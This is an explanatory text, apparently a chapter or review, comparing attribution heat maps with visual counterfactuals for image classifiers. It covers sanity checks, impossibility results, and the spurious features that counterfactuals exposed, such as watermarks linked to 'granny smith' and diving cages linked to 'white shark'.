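Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location. Let A^k_ij be the value of map k at row i and column j, S the class score and Z the number of locations. Grad-CAM gives every map a weight and adds up the weighted maps:

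a_k = (1/Z) × the sum over i and j of ∂S/∂A^k_ij

heat map = max(0, the sum over k of a_k × A^k)

Grad-CAM marks evidence for a class but leaves out evidence against it. Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.8, while another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.3. Where their values are 2 and 1, the heat map shows the weighted sum, 1.3. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9 and the heat map shows 0.

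Integrated gradients compare the image with a baseline, an image that is supposed to contain no evidence and is usually black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

The averaging helps when the gradient at the image is close to zero. Once a patch is bright enough, brightening it further barely changes the score, so a gradient map leaves it blank. The path from the black image includes darker versions of the patch, where changes in brightness still affect the score.

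Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For an image, the calculation starts with every pixel at its baseline value, restores the pixels one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. Four pixels can be restored in 24 orders, but a photograph has far too many orders to try, so SHAP, the most common method of this kind, estimates the averages. On images, it usually restores groups of pixels together.

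Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

### The same answer four times

For the four-pixel classifier, whose original image has the value 0.5 everywhere, the methods give these results:

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
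| Integrated gradients from black | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values from black | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Difference map, l_2 budget of 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

Grad-CAM is missing because this classifier has no convolutional layer. Since the score is a weighted sum, each integrated gradient is the pixel's weight times its change from the baseline. The four attributions sum to 0.5, the rise in the score from −2 for a black image to −1.5 for the original. (Adebayo and colleagues' formula for this case contains a stray factor of one half, which would make the sum 0.25.) The Shapley values equal the integrated gradients because restoring a pixel changes a weighted sum by the same amount, whichever pixels were restored before it.

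The difference map is 0.2 times the gradient, so for this classifier and this distance, the counterfactual adds only the new confidence, 0.57, to what the gradient already shows. With an l_1 budget, the difference map would not be a multiple of the gradient, because the smallest l_1 change that flips the decision leaves the second pixel unchanged.

The agreement with integrated gradients is partly a coincidence, since it depends on all the pixels having the same value. In the image (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which the classifier assigns to the target class with a score of 0.5, the integrated gradients from a black baseline are (2, 0.5, 0, 0). The fourth pixel's attribution is 0 because the pixel is already black, although its gradient is still −2.

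### How the methods part

Most of the agreement disappears when the score isn't a weighted sum. Suppose a second classifier has the same score as the four-pixel classifier, plus 8 × max(0, x₃ − 0.7). The extra term is zero unless the third pixel is brighter than 0.7, so the original image still has a score of −1.5 and a gradient of (2, 1, 0, −2). Integrated gradients and Shapley values computed from a black baseline also stay the same, because the third pixel only moves between 0 and 0.5, so all three methods give that pixel a zero.

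The best image within an l_2 budget of 0.6 is now (0.72, 0.61, 1, 0.28). It uses most of the budget on the third pixel and reaches a confidence of 0.87 instead of 0.57. An exact search for a counterfactual would therefore reveal a feature that the three heat maps don't show. But a search that starts at the original and follows the gradient would still return the old answer of (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1). To find the new one, it would have to start from an image where the third pixel is already brighter than 0.7.

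Complete methods can also disagree with each other. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two pixel values, which are 0.5 and 0.3. Integrated gradients from a black baseline give (0, 0.3), because the second pixel is smaller throughout the path. Shapley values give (0.15, 0.15), because the score rises by 0.3 only when the last pixel is restored from black, and each pixel is last in half of the possible orders. Both pairs add up to the score of 0.3. Blackening only the first pixel would also lower the score by 0.3, but integrated gradients assign that pixel 0 and Shapley values assign it 0.15.

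### What "operational meaning" amounts to

Augustin and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations have an advantage over explanations based on sensitivity or feature attribution because their direct connection to the classifier's decision gives them an "operational meaning". Anyone can test a counterfactual by running the classifier on it, but an attribution of 0.15 can't be tested this way because no single change to the image has to alter the score by 0.15.

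This is a good argument against integrated gradients and Shapley values, but a weaker one against the gradient, which predicts exactly what happens when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. It also applies less to simple classifiers. In the four-pixel example, returning the first pixel to black lowers the score by 1, which is that pixel's attribution. For a counterfactual, the test also covers only the whole change. If a search alters both the ears and the fur of a cat, the new confidence doesn't show whether changing the ears alone would have been enough.

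People often say that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect a classifier's output, but not which features in those parts matter. A signed gradient map does show whether to brighten or darken each pixel, but viewers can rarely picture the combined result of thousands of small changes. The greater limitation is that a heat map only colours parts of an existing photograph, so it can hardly reveal that a classifier would respond to something missing from it, such as the bars of a cage in a picture of a white shark.

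Wachter and colleagues raised a related objection to methods that explain one decision by fitting a simple model around it. Such a model can be accurate, easy to understand or valid over a large region, but improving one of these tends to worsen another. They knew of no work on explaining these limits to lay people. In their own examples, estimates of a variable's importance varied widely even with only one variable.

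### Evidence that a counterfactual leaves out

Attributions are better than counterfactuals at showing what a decision rests on, as the image (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) illustrates. To strengthen the classifier's decision for the target class, a search can only brighten the second pixel, because the first is already fully bright, the fourth is already fully dark, and the third has no effect. The difference map therefore marks only the second pixel, which is misleading because integrated gradients credit the first with 2 of the 2.5 points by which the score exceeds that of a black image.

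A counterfactual toward the other class would darken the first pixel and brighten the fourth. This would show that the fourth pixel's darkness matters, which the attributions computed from a black baseline do not show. If that pixel had been 0.5, the score would have been −0.5 and the decision would have changed.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that relates counterfactuals to necessary causes, because the original output depended on the features that changed. That work relates attributions to sufficient causes, because a feature that contributes strongly in many contexts is likely to produce the output whatever the other features are. The division is approximate. In the four-pixel image, brightening the first pixel and darkening the fourth can flip the decision, but brightening the first two pixels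 as far as possible also brings the score to the boundary, so no particular pixel has to change.

A counterfactual also shows only one of many possible changes, while an attribution covers all the pixels and takes much less computation. A gradient map needs one gradient computation, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used 20 steps for integrated gradients in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A counterfactual search with 75 steps from each of five starting points, as in Boreiko and colleagues' work, takes 375 steps. Attributions also work on ordinary classifiers and can explain the predicted class without the user having to choose another class as a target.

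### Do heat maps depend on the classifier?

Many heat maps look convincing because they outline the object in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, produces very similar pictures. They therefore devised two tests, which they called sanity checks.

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and made a new heat map at each stage. A heat map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The process took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They also randomized single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

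Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, and combining it with Grad-CAM failed in the same way. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random.

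In the second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training images. Such a network contains no information about the real classes. Gradient maps again changed substantially, but integrated gradients still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could have mistaken for a sensible explanation.

This happens because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets an attribution of zero, whatever the network has learned. In an image of a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero attribution.

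A budget search that changes pixels directly should pass these tests easily, because it maximizes the output of the network it explains. Methods that use an image generator are less certain to pass. One diffusion method failed in a similar way when it drew much the same eel with and without the classifier it was supposed to explain.

### Objections to the sanity checks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good heat map should depend on what the network has learned, but argue that the first test is a poor way to rank methods. Adebayo and colleagues had measured how much the maps changed partly with the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two pictures. Binder and colleagues proved that two maps of unrelated noise score close to the minimum on this index. Methods that produce noisy maps,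 including gradient methods, therefore do well on the test.

Their second argument is that randomizing layers can leave some of a network's behavior intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whether the upper layers are trained or random, and a faithful heat map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some similarity between the two maps is therefore a sign of accuracy. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomizing one layer may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of such a network before and after randomization remained strongly correlated.

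They also compared the methods in a different test, which replaces the most highly rated parts of a photograph with blurred copies and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed gradient maps and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the sanity checks. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, also clearly outperformed those two methods.

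Guided backpropagation's failure is still hard to excuse when every layer is random, because the lower layers then contain nothing learned. Binder and colleagues' objections are convincing for smaller differences between methods. The 2021 paper *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* also found that results depend on how the weights are randomized, and that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomization.

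Researchers still use the test but rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) combines the test with tests of location and faithfulness, on the grounds that a heat map can score well on those two while being largely independent of the network.

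These other tests also have problems. Location tests compare the heat map with an outline of the object, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* notes that a classifier may rely on the background, in which case an accurate heat map would score badly. Deletion tests remove the highest-rated pixels first and check whether the classifier's confidence falls quickly. An image with holes is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so the fall in confidence may be due to the holes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the outcome also depends on the size of the removed patches, on what replaces them, and on whether one measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong heat map, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on existing measures.

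### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether attributions can answer simple questions about how a classifier would respond to a change, such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. The second question matters if, for example, the feature is a watermark on an X-ray.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. Consider any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it recognizes the first behaviour in any network that has it, and its sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour.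 The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves a sum of 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

A score that depends on one pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black. In one network, the score rises steadily from 0 at black to 0.9 at 0.5, and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 at black to 1 at 0.4, then falls to 0.9 at 0.5 and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.9 in both networks, although brightening the pixel raises the first score and lowers the second. The proof constructs such pairs for any attribution and any two behaviours near the image by changing the score somewhere between the image and the baseline.

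The theorem applies only to classes of networks flexible enough to bend in this way, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear classifiers, for which attributions give the right answer. It also doesn't apply to gradients when the change is small enough, though gradients can fail for larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case result might reveal little about the networks people train in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and observed how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but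 no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps than it sounds. Each feature was a single pixel, and the tests sampled ten pixels per image. People usually read a heat map to find a region rather than to predict the effect of one pixel, and SHAP had estimated its values for groups of pixels. A test that changed whole regions would have been closer to how people use heat maps.

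Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the classifier directly, by changing the feature and looking at the output. They prove that this works if the output cannot change too abruptly. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen values, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of

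1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. But the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations.

A counterfactual search also queries the classifier, but it uses gradients to choose which images to try, so it can handle 150,528 pixel values. If it finds an image that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence, this shows that the classifier responds to the change, but a failed search is inconclusive. The theorem is therefore a reason to use counterfactuals for questions about what would happen if the image changed, but it doesn't apply to questions about what contributes to a score.

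### Correlated features

Two further problems affect both kinds of explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings of features by overall importance to a model. If two features are strongly correlated, training can produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and retraining can produce an equally good one that relies mainly on the second. A ranking faithful to each model must then change between them. The only stable alternative is to average over many models and report the two features as tied. The paper reports this instability in 68% of the 77 public data sets surveyed.

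Their results concern rankings for a whole model, mostly on tabular data, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated. A counterfactual doesn't avoid this problem, because it too describes one trained classifier. If another classifier with the same accuracy relies on the beak instead of the wing, a faithful counterfactual for it should change the beak.

The other problem is that a classifier can use a feature unrelated to the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two measurements. The first is the class, coded as −1 or 1, plus some noise. The second, called a suppressor, is that same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the class perfectly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1.

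The fourth pixel of the four-pixel classifier could be a suppressor. Suppose it measures only stray light, which also brightens the first pixel. Its weight of −2 then corrects the first pixel for that light. The gradient marks the fourth pixel as strongly as the first, and an l_2 counterfactual darkens it, although its brightness alone gives no information about the class. The 2021 paper *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* found in tests on artificial data that SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods also gave importance to suppressors.

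The gradient and the counterfactual both correctly show that the classifier responds to the fourth pixel, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the target class has a dark fourth pixel. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same point about acting on a counterfactual, since changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real outcome. The example also limits the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues that the best possible classifier's gradient ignores distractors, because the noise here is a distractor on its own, yet the best classifier has to use it.

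### Baseline against budget

Somebody has to choose the budget for a visual counterfactual, as Augustin and colleagues concede, but attributions that start from a baseline involve a choice that is at least as arbitrary. For the original four-pixel image, a white baseline gives integrated gradients of (−1, −0.5, 0, 1), the exact opposite of the result from a black baseline. A grey baseline of 0.5 is identical to the image, so every attribution is zero.

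Each of these answers is correct for its own baseline. The first pixel raises the score relative to black, because it is brighter than black, and lowers it relative to white, because it is darker than white. The second classifier responds to the third pixel only above 0.7, and the white baseline gives that pixel −2.4, an effect the black baseline missed. But a viewer who sees only the heat map cannot tell which baseline was used. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, the choice of baseline also affected how well integrated gradients predicted a network's behaviour, and nothing indicated in advance which baseline was right.

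Choosing a budget is less of a problem than choosing a baseline. In the four-pixel example, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.6 triples every change but doesn't alter their signs or proportions. With a neural network, a larger budget can introduce new features, but the viewer can see this happen in a row of images arranged in order of increasing budget. Baselines have no natural order of this kind.

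Counterfactuals require more choices in total, though. A user has to pick a budget, a target class, a distance, a search method and perhaps a generator. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists comparable choices for attributions, including the baseline, the path from it to the image, and the definition of an absent feature. In a photograph, an absent region could be blacked out, blurred or filled in by a generator, and each option gives a different heat map.

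### Masks with a fixed area

Some methods combine a heat map with a change to the image. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a 2017 method by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, which learns a mask that marks where to blur an image so that the class probability changes. The method must balance a small mask against a large change in probability, which is the same difficulty as choosing λ in the weighted sum for counterfactuals.

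In 2019, Fong and colleagues fixed the area of the mask instead. For a chosen share of the image, say 10%, the method searches for the region that keeps the class score as high as possible when everything outside it is blurred. It can also search for the region whose blurring lowers the score most. Fixing the area sets a budget for deletion, and repeating the search with several areas gives a series of masks much like a series of counterfactuals at growing budgets.

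Unlike an ordinary heat map, the resulting mask can be tested directly, because anyone can blur the region and check the score. But a mask can only remove evidence. If deleting a pixel of the four-pixel image means turning it black, the best deletion removes the fourth pixel and raises the score to −0.5. Deleting more pixels doesn't raise the score further, so deletion alone never reaches the target class. A counterfactual reaches it by also brightening the first pixel.

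### Swapping regions between photographs

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) use a second photograph to show what evidence the first one lacks. To explain why a network classified a bird as a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, they take a picture that the network classifies as a cormorant and look for parts of it that would change the decision if swapped into the first picture.

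The exchange takes place inside the network, whose convolutional layers turn each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of cells with 512 features each. The method tries replacing each of the 49 cells of the first picture with each of the 49 cells of the second, 2,401 combinations in all, and keeps the exchange that most raises the score for "cormorant". It repeats this with the remaining cells until the predicted class changes. This is a search for the smallest change, measured by the number of cells exchanged, but choosing the best exchange at each step does not guarantee the smallest number.

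On photographs of 200 bird species, the network changed its answer after an average of 7.4 cell exchanges when the second species was chosen at random, and 5.3 when it was similar to the first. The selected cells lay on the bird 97% of the time. Goyal and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the second photograph. The most important cell in the first picture stayed the same in 78% of cases across different photographs of one species, but in only 42% across photographs of different species. The explanation therefore depends on the alternative species, as it should, but also to some extent on the photograph used to represent it.

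The viewer sees two pictures with matching regions marked, such as two beaks, and can compare real features without artefacts from a search. However, the classifier's upper layers received a grid of mixed features, not a picture. Goyal and colleagues paste the regions together for illustration, but the network might not classify the pasted picture the same way. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In a small teaching experiment, the method had no clear advantage over Grad-CAM.

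### Attributions from counterfactual images

Goldwasser and Hooker work in the opposite direction and compute attributions from finished counterfactuals. Their scores refer to named attributes, such as lipstick or facial hair, instead of pixels. For each attribute a, they train a small model g_a to estimate from an image whether the attribute is present. With x as the original and x′ as the counterfactual, the score is

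φ_a = g_a(x′) − g_a(x)

A score of −0.6 for lipstick means the estimated probability of lipstick fell by 0.6. Goldwasser and Hooker also average the scores over many images. They first reverse the sign of the scores for counterfactuals that lower the classifier's output, so that opposite changes do not cancel out.

They applied this to classifiers of celebrity photographs, using 26 attributes and 100 counterfactuals per classifier. For a classifier that labels people as male or female, the largest average scores were for lipstick, heavy make-up, facial hair, arched eyebrows and wavy hair. This list summarizes changes that a person would otherwise have to find by looking through a hundred pairs of pictures. Pixel heat maps provide no comparable summary, because lipstick is in a different place in every photograph.

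The scores can include only attributes that have labels. In one counterfactual the hair had become much shorter, but the change did not appear in the scores because the data had no label for hair length. The scores also describe how the image changed, not necessarily why the classifier's answer changed. If the generator tends to remove make-up whenever it removes lipstick, both get a high score even if the classifier responds only to lipstick.

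For pixels, integrated gradients can avoid this confusion if the original image is the baseline and the counterfactual is the end of the path. In the four-pixel example with a budget of 0.6, the attributions are (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.8). Each entry is the part of the score's rise due to that pixel's change, and the entries sum to the full rise of 1.8, from −1.5 to 0.3. If an image generator had also brightened the third pixel, the difference map would show that change, but its share of the rise would be zero. This baseline is not arbitrary, but for a neural network the shares still depend on the path between the two images.

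| Method | What it shows | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The effect of a tiny change to each pixel | One gradient computation | It misses the effects of larger changes and is often noisy |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse regions with evidence for a class | A convolutional layer | It hides fine detail and evidence against the class |
| Integrated gradients | Each pixel's share of the score's change from a baseline | A baseline and a few dozen gradients | Another baseline can reverse the signs; the input's outline can pass for an explanation |
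| Shapley values | The average effect of restoring a pixel or region | A baseline and many evaluations | The average may match no actual change; large images need rough estimates |
| Fixed-area mask | The region that best preserves or removes the score | An area and a way to delete | Blurred images are unnatural; absent features never appear |
| Region swap | Parts of another photograph that would change the class | A target class, a second photograph and access to the network's features | The result depends on the photograph; the pasted picture is only an illustration |
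| Visual counterfactual | One changed image that raises confidence in the target class | A target, a distance, a budget and a long search, often with a robust classifier or a generator | It omits other routes and evidence already present; it can contain noise or the generator's own additions |
| Attribute scores | Named attributes that differ between original and counterfactual | Counterfactual images and labelled attributes | Changes without a label disappear; a changed attribute may not have affected the classifier |

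## What have visual counterfactuals revealed about real classifiers?

Searching for a visual counterfactual can add features that the original photograph lacks, which has revealed several faults in real classifiers. The best-documented fault involves "granny smith", the ImageNet class for a green apple. When Boreiko and colleagues changed photographs toward this class, marks resembling text kept appearing. In one example, lettering spread across a photograph of bell peppers, and the robust classifier's confidence in "granny smith" reached 0.94.

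### From a strange picture to a confirmed fault

Text has nothing to do with apples, so Boreiko and colleagues looked through the roughly 1,300 training photographs for the "granny smith" class. Almost none showed text in the scene itself, but 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarked photographs, but "granny smith" seemed to be the only one with such a large share from a single agency.

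Next, they added a copy of the iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs of all classes and ran three classifiers on them. Adding the watermark to the photograph of bell peppers changed the robust classifier's decision to "granny smith", with a confidence of 0.65. The table shows the results for the whole test set. Precision is the share of photographs labelled "granny smith" that really show one, and recall is the share of real Granny Smiths that the classifier finds.

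| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Precision for "granny smith" | Recall for "granny smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, a larger network | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

Adding the watermark to otherwise unchanged photographs shows that the classifier responds to the watermark itself. The search alone could not show this, because it changes the whole image at once, and a change of colour alongside the lettering might have caused most of the shift toward the target class. The watermarks in the training photographs show only that a classifier could have learned the association. The test also works on ordinary classifiers, for which a search in image space returns mostly noise. Their precision fell even further than the robust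 network's.

The percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smiths, the average per class after Boreiko and colleagues set aside 20,000 of the 50,000 test photographs for calibration. If that is the right number, the number of photographs from other classes labelled "granny smith" rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for the EfficientNet. The watermark therefore pushed only 10 to 19 more photographs, out of about 30,000, into the class, but precision fell steeply because the class is so small.

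The four-pixel classifier shows how a feature can affect the score but change few decisions. Suppose a watermark turns the first pixel fully bright and changes nothing else. In the original image, this raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5 and the confidence from 0.18 to 0.38, so the decision stays the same. If the fourth pixel had been 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same watermark would have raised the score from −0.9 to 0.1 and changed the decision. Counting changed decisions misses the effect on the first image, so it is better to report the average change in confidence as well.

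The watermark also caused errors unrelated to apples. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 14 percentage points of overall accuracy, which Boreiko and colleagues attribute to lines in the watermark that resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". They argue that nothing in the watermark resembles an apple, so the extra Granny Smith predictions must come from the training photographs. A control using another agency's watermark of the same size would make this argument stronger. If that watermark produced just as many false Granny Smith predictions, the classifiers would be responding to text in general.

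They also suggest that JFT-300M, a private image collection used to train the EfficientNet, contains the same watermarks. The result hardly supports this, because the network was also trained on ImageNet's apple images.

### Cages and anglers

When the target was "white shark", the search often added grid-like structures to the image. In one example, Boreiko and colleagues started from a photograph of a coral reef. The search added a shark entering from the left when the target was "tiger shark", but only a grid when it was "white shark". Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the diving cage that protects the photographer, and the classifier had evidently learned to use the bars as evidence of a white shark.

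The comparison between sharks is a useful control. If the search simply tended to draw grids in underwater scenes, it should have drawn them for "tiger shark" and "hammerhead" too, but it did not. The counterfactuals exposed the fault without a photograph of a white shark, which a heat map would have required.

Photographs altered toward "tench" gained human fingers and sometimes faces. Anglers like to pose with this fish, so many of the training photographs include their hands. Researchers already knew about this association, so the case is more a check on the method than a discovery. All three faults also appeared with an l_2 budget, but not with an l_1 budget, which produced mostly artefacts.

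The evidence for cages and hands is weaker than for the watermark, because Boreiko and colleagues did not add cages or hands to ordinary photographs and count the resulting errors. Drawing bars over photographs of tiger sharks would be a fairly easy way to test cages. Testing hands would be harder because the hand has to hold the fish convincingly, and a badly pasted one could change the classifier's output for other reasons.

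### Does another classifier have the same fault?

In their 2022 paper on diffusion models, Augustin and colleagues looked for the three faults again and found all of them in the robust network. With two ordinary classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin, cages and human features appeared in only some of the pictures, and no lettering appeared on the apples. Both classifiers were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, which may have weakened the association between apples and watermarks, though the paper does not settle this.

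The missing lettering is moderately good evidence that these two classifiers don't share the fault, since the diffusion model did draw lettering for the robust network. But the watermark test would settle the question with a single run through the test photographs. It is worth running even on accurate classifiers, because the EfficientNet was the most accurate of the three in that test and still failed.

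The same paper reported two faults that the robust network and both ordinary classifiers shared to different degrees. Changing a photograph toward "bee" added flowers instead of a bee, and changing one toward "tiger cat" added a tiger's face. In the training photographs of bees, the flowers are often much larger than the insect. The training photographs of tiger cats include actual tigers, even though ImageNet has a separate class for them.

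These two problems need different fixes. A classifier that recognises bees by their flowers needs training photographs of bees away from flowers and of flowers without bees. If counterfactuals for "tiger cat" show a tiger's face, the classifier has accurately learned incorrect labels, and the labels need to be corrected.

### Errors that come from the name of a class

Some classifiers have no labelled set of training photographs for each class. CLIP, for example, was trained on images and captions, and can classify a photograph by picking the class name that matches it best. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) looked for CLIP's mistakes by comparing it with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. They gave an image generator a prompt such as "a photograph of a waffle iron", then adjusted the generator's inputs to raise CLIP's confidence in "waffle iron" as far as possible above the ConvNeXt's.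 These images are not visual counterfactuals in the strict sense, because there is no original photograph they must stay close to, but the same method can also make counterfactuals.

The search turned the waffle iron into a plain waffle. For "steel arch bridge" it produced a stone bridge, for "wooden spoon" a spoon on a wooden table, and for "space bar" the words "space bar" in front of a starry background. In each case, CLIP responded to parts of the class name even though the image lacked the object that the whole name refers to.

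CLIP might misclassify a generated image because of some invisible flaw, so Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, for real photographs of the same things. CLIP made the same mistakes on photographs of waffles, arch bridges, spoons on wooden tables and bars in space. This kind of search is a good alternative to pasting in a watermark when the suspected feature is a whole scene. It shows that the error happens on real photographs, but it isolates the cause less well, because photographs of waffles differ from those of waffle irons in many ways.

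The paper also repeats a definition from earlier work, which calls a spurious feature harmful if it can lead a classifier to predict a class whose object is not in the picture. Its example is graffiti, which classifiers mistake for a freight car because so many freight cars in ImageNet are covered in it. The watermark on the bell peppers also meets this definition. A feature that only adds some confidence when the right object is present may never cause an error.

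### Testing thousands of suspects

In all these cases, a person had to notice something odd in a picture. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) automates part of this work. Its main example is a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars using features from DINOv3, a foundation model (a large network that other developers build on).

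The method starts with a public list of 6,144 directions in CLIP's feature space, each roughly corresponding to a visual concept. It fits a simple approximation of the classifier in that space to narrow the list to the few directions that seem to matter. For each one, it sets a photograph's value to the highest or lowest found in real photographs and uses an image generator to produce the corresponding image. The real classifier then classifies the new image. A change of decision counts only if a second measurement confirms that the concept increased or decreased as intended.

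For the class "freight car", a direction that changes the body of the car ranked first, and the body is legitimate evidence for the class. Rail tracks ranked second, with 40 confirmed changes of decision, and graffiti third. The link with graffiti was already known, but the one with tracks was new. The classifier responded specifically to a central view down a receding track. It still labelled many of the altered images "freight car" when they contained no car.

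Another experiment shows why the confirmation step matters. The researchers planted a fault by selecting the training photographs so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat" rather than "lifeboat". In the approximation, the water jet changed 444 decisions, and a direction with the automatic label "hertfordshire" changed 309. On the generated images, the real classifier changed its decision in 109 of the water jet cases, and the second measurement confirmed that the water jet had changed as intended in 92 of those. Only 4 changes for "hertfordshire" passed both checks. Without these checks, a developer would have considered the two directions similarly strong explanations, although "hertfordshire" was nearly worthless.

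To repair a classifier, the researchers trained it further on images in which they had changed only the spurious feature and kept the original label. For the fireboat classifier with the planted fault, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, where the fault had done the most harm. For the train cars, the average accuracy over four groups (freight and passenger cars, with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small and was measured on small groups. Before the repair, the classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. One more correct answer among the 28 freight cars would raise the average by 0.9 points.

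A classifier that depends on a spurious feature, such as the railway tracks, can still do well on a test set where that feature usually predicts the correct class. The fault would matter more to someone who uses the classifier on photographs of empty railway lines. However, the entire scene often changes in the altered images, so the tracks may not be the only thing that changed the decision. For both pairs of ImageNet classes, the paper's first author judged which directions were spurious.

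### Damage to the retina

Doctors know what a diseased eye looks like, so researchers can compare a classifier's evidence with theirs. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues trained classifiers on a collection of nearly 46,000 photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They left out mild cases, on which both doctors and networks tend to be uncertain.

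Their robust classifier was far less accurate than the plain one, which would be unacceptable in a clinic, so they built a new classifier that averages the two classifiers' confidences. They also turned each counterfactual into a heat map by keeping the pixels that had changed most. They compared these heat maps with outlines of the damage on 41 photographs from another collection, measuring overlap as the shared area divided by the total area.

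| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy on a separate collection | Accuracy under attack | Overlap: counterfactual | Overlap: guided backpropagation | Overlap: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.5% | 89.5% | 15.2% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Robust | 78.4% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average of both | 89.7% | 87.9% | 19.4% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

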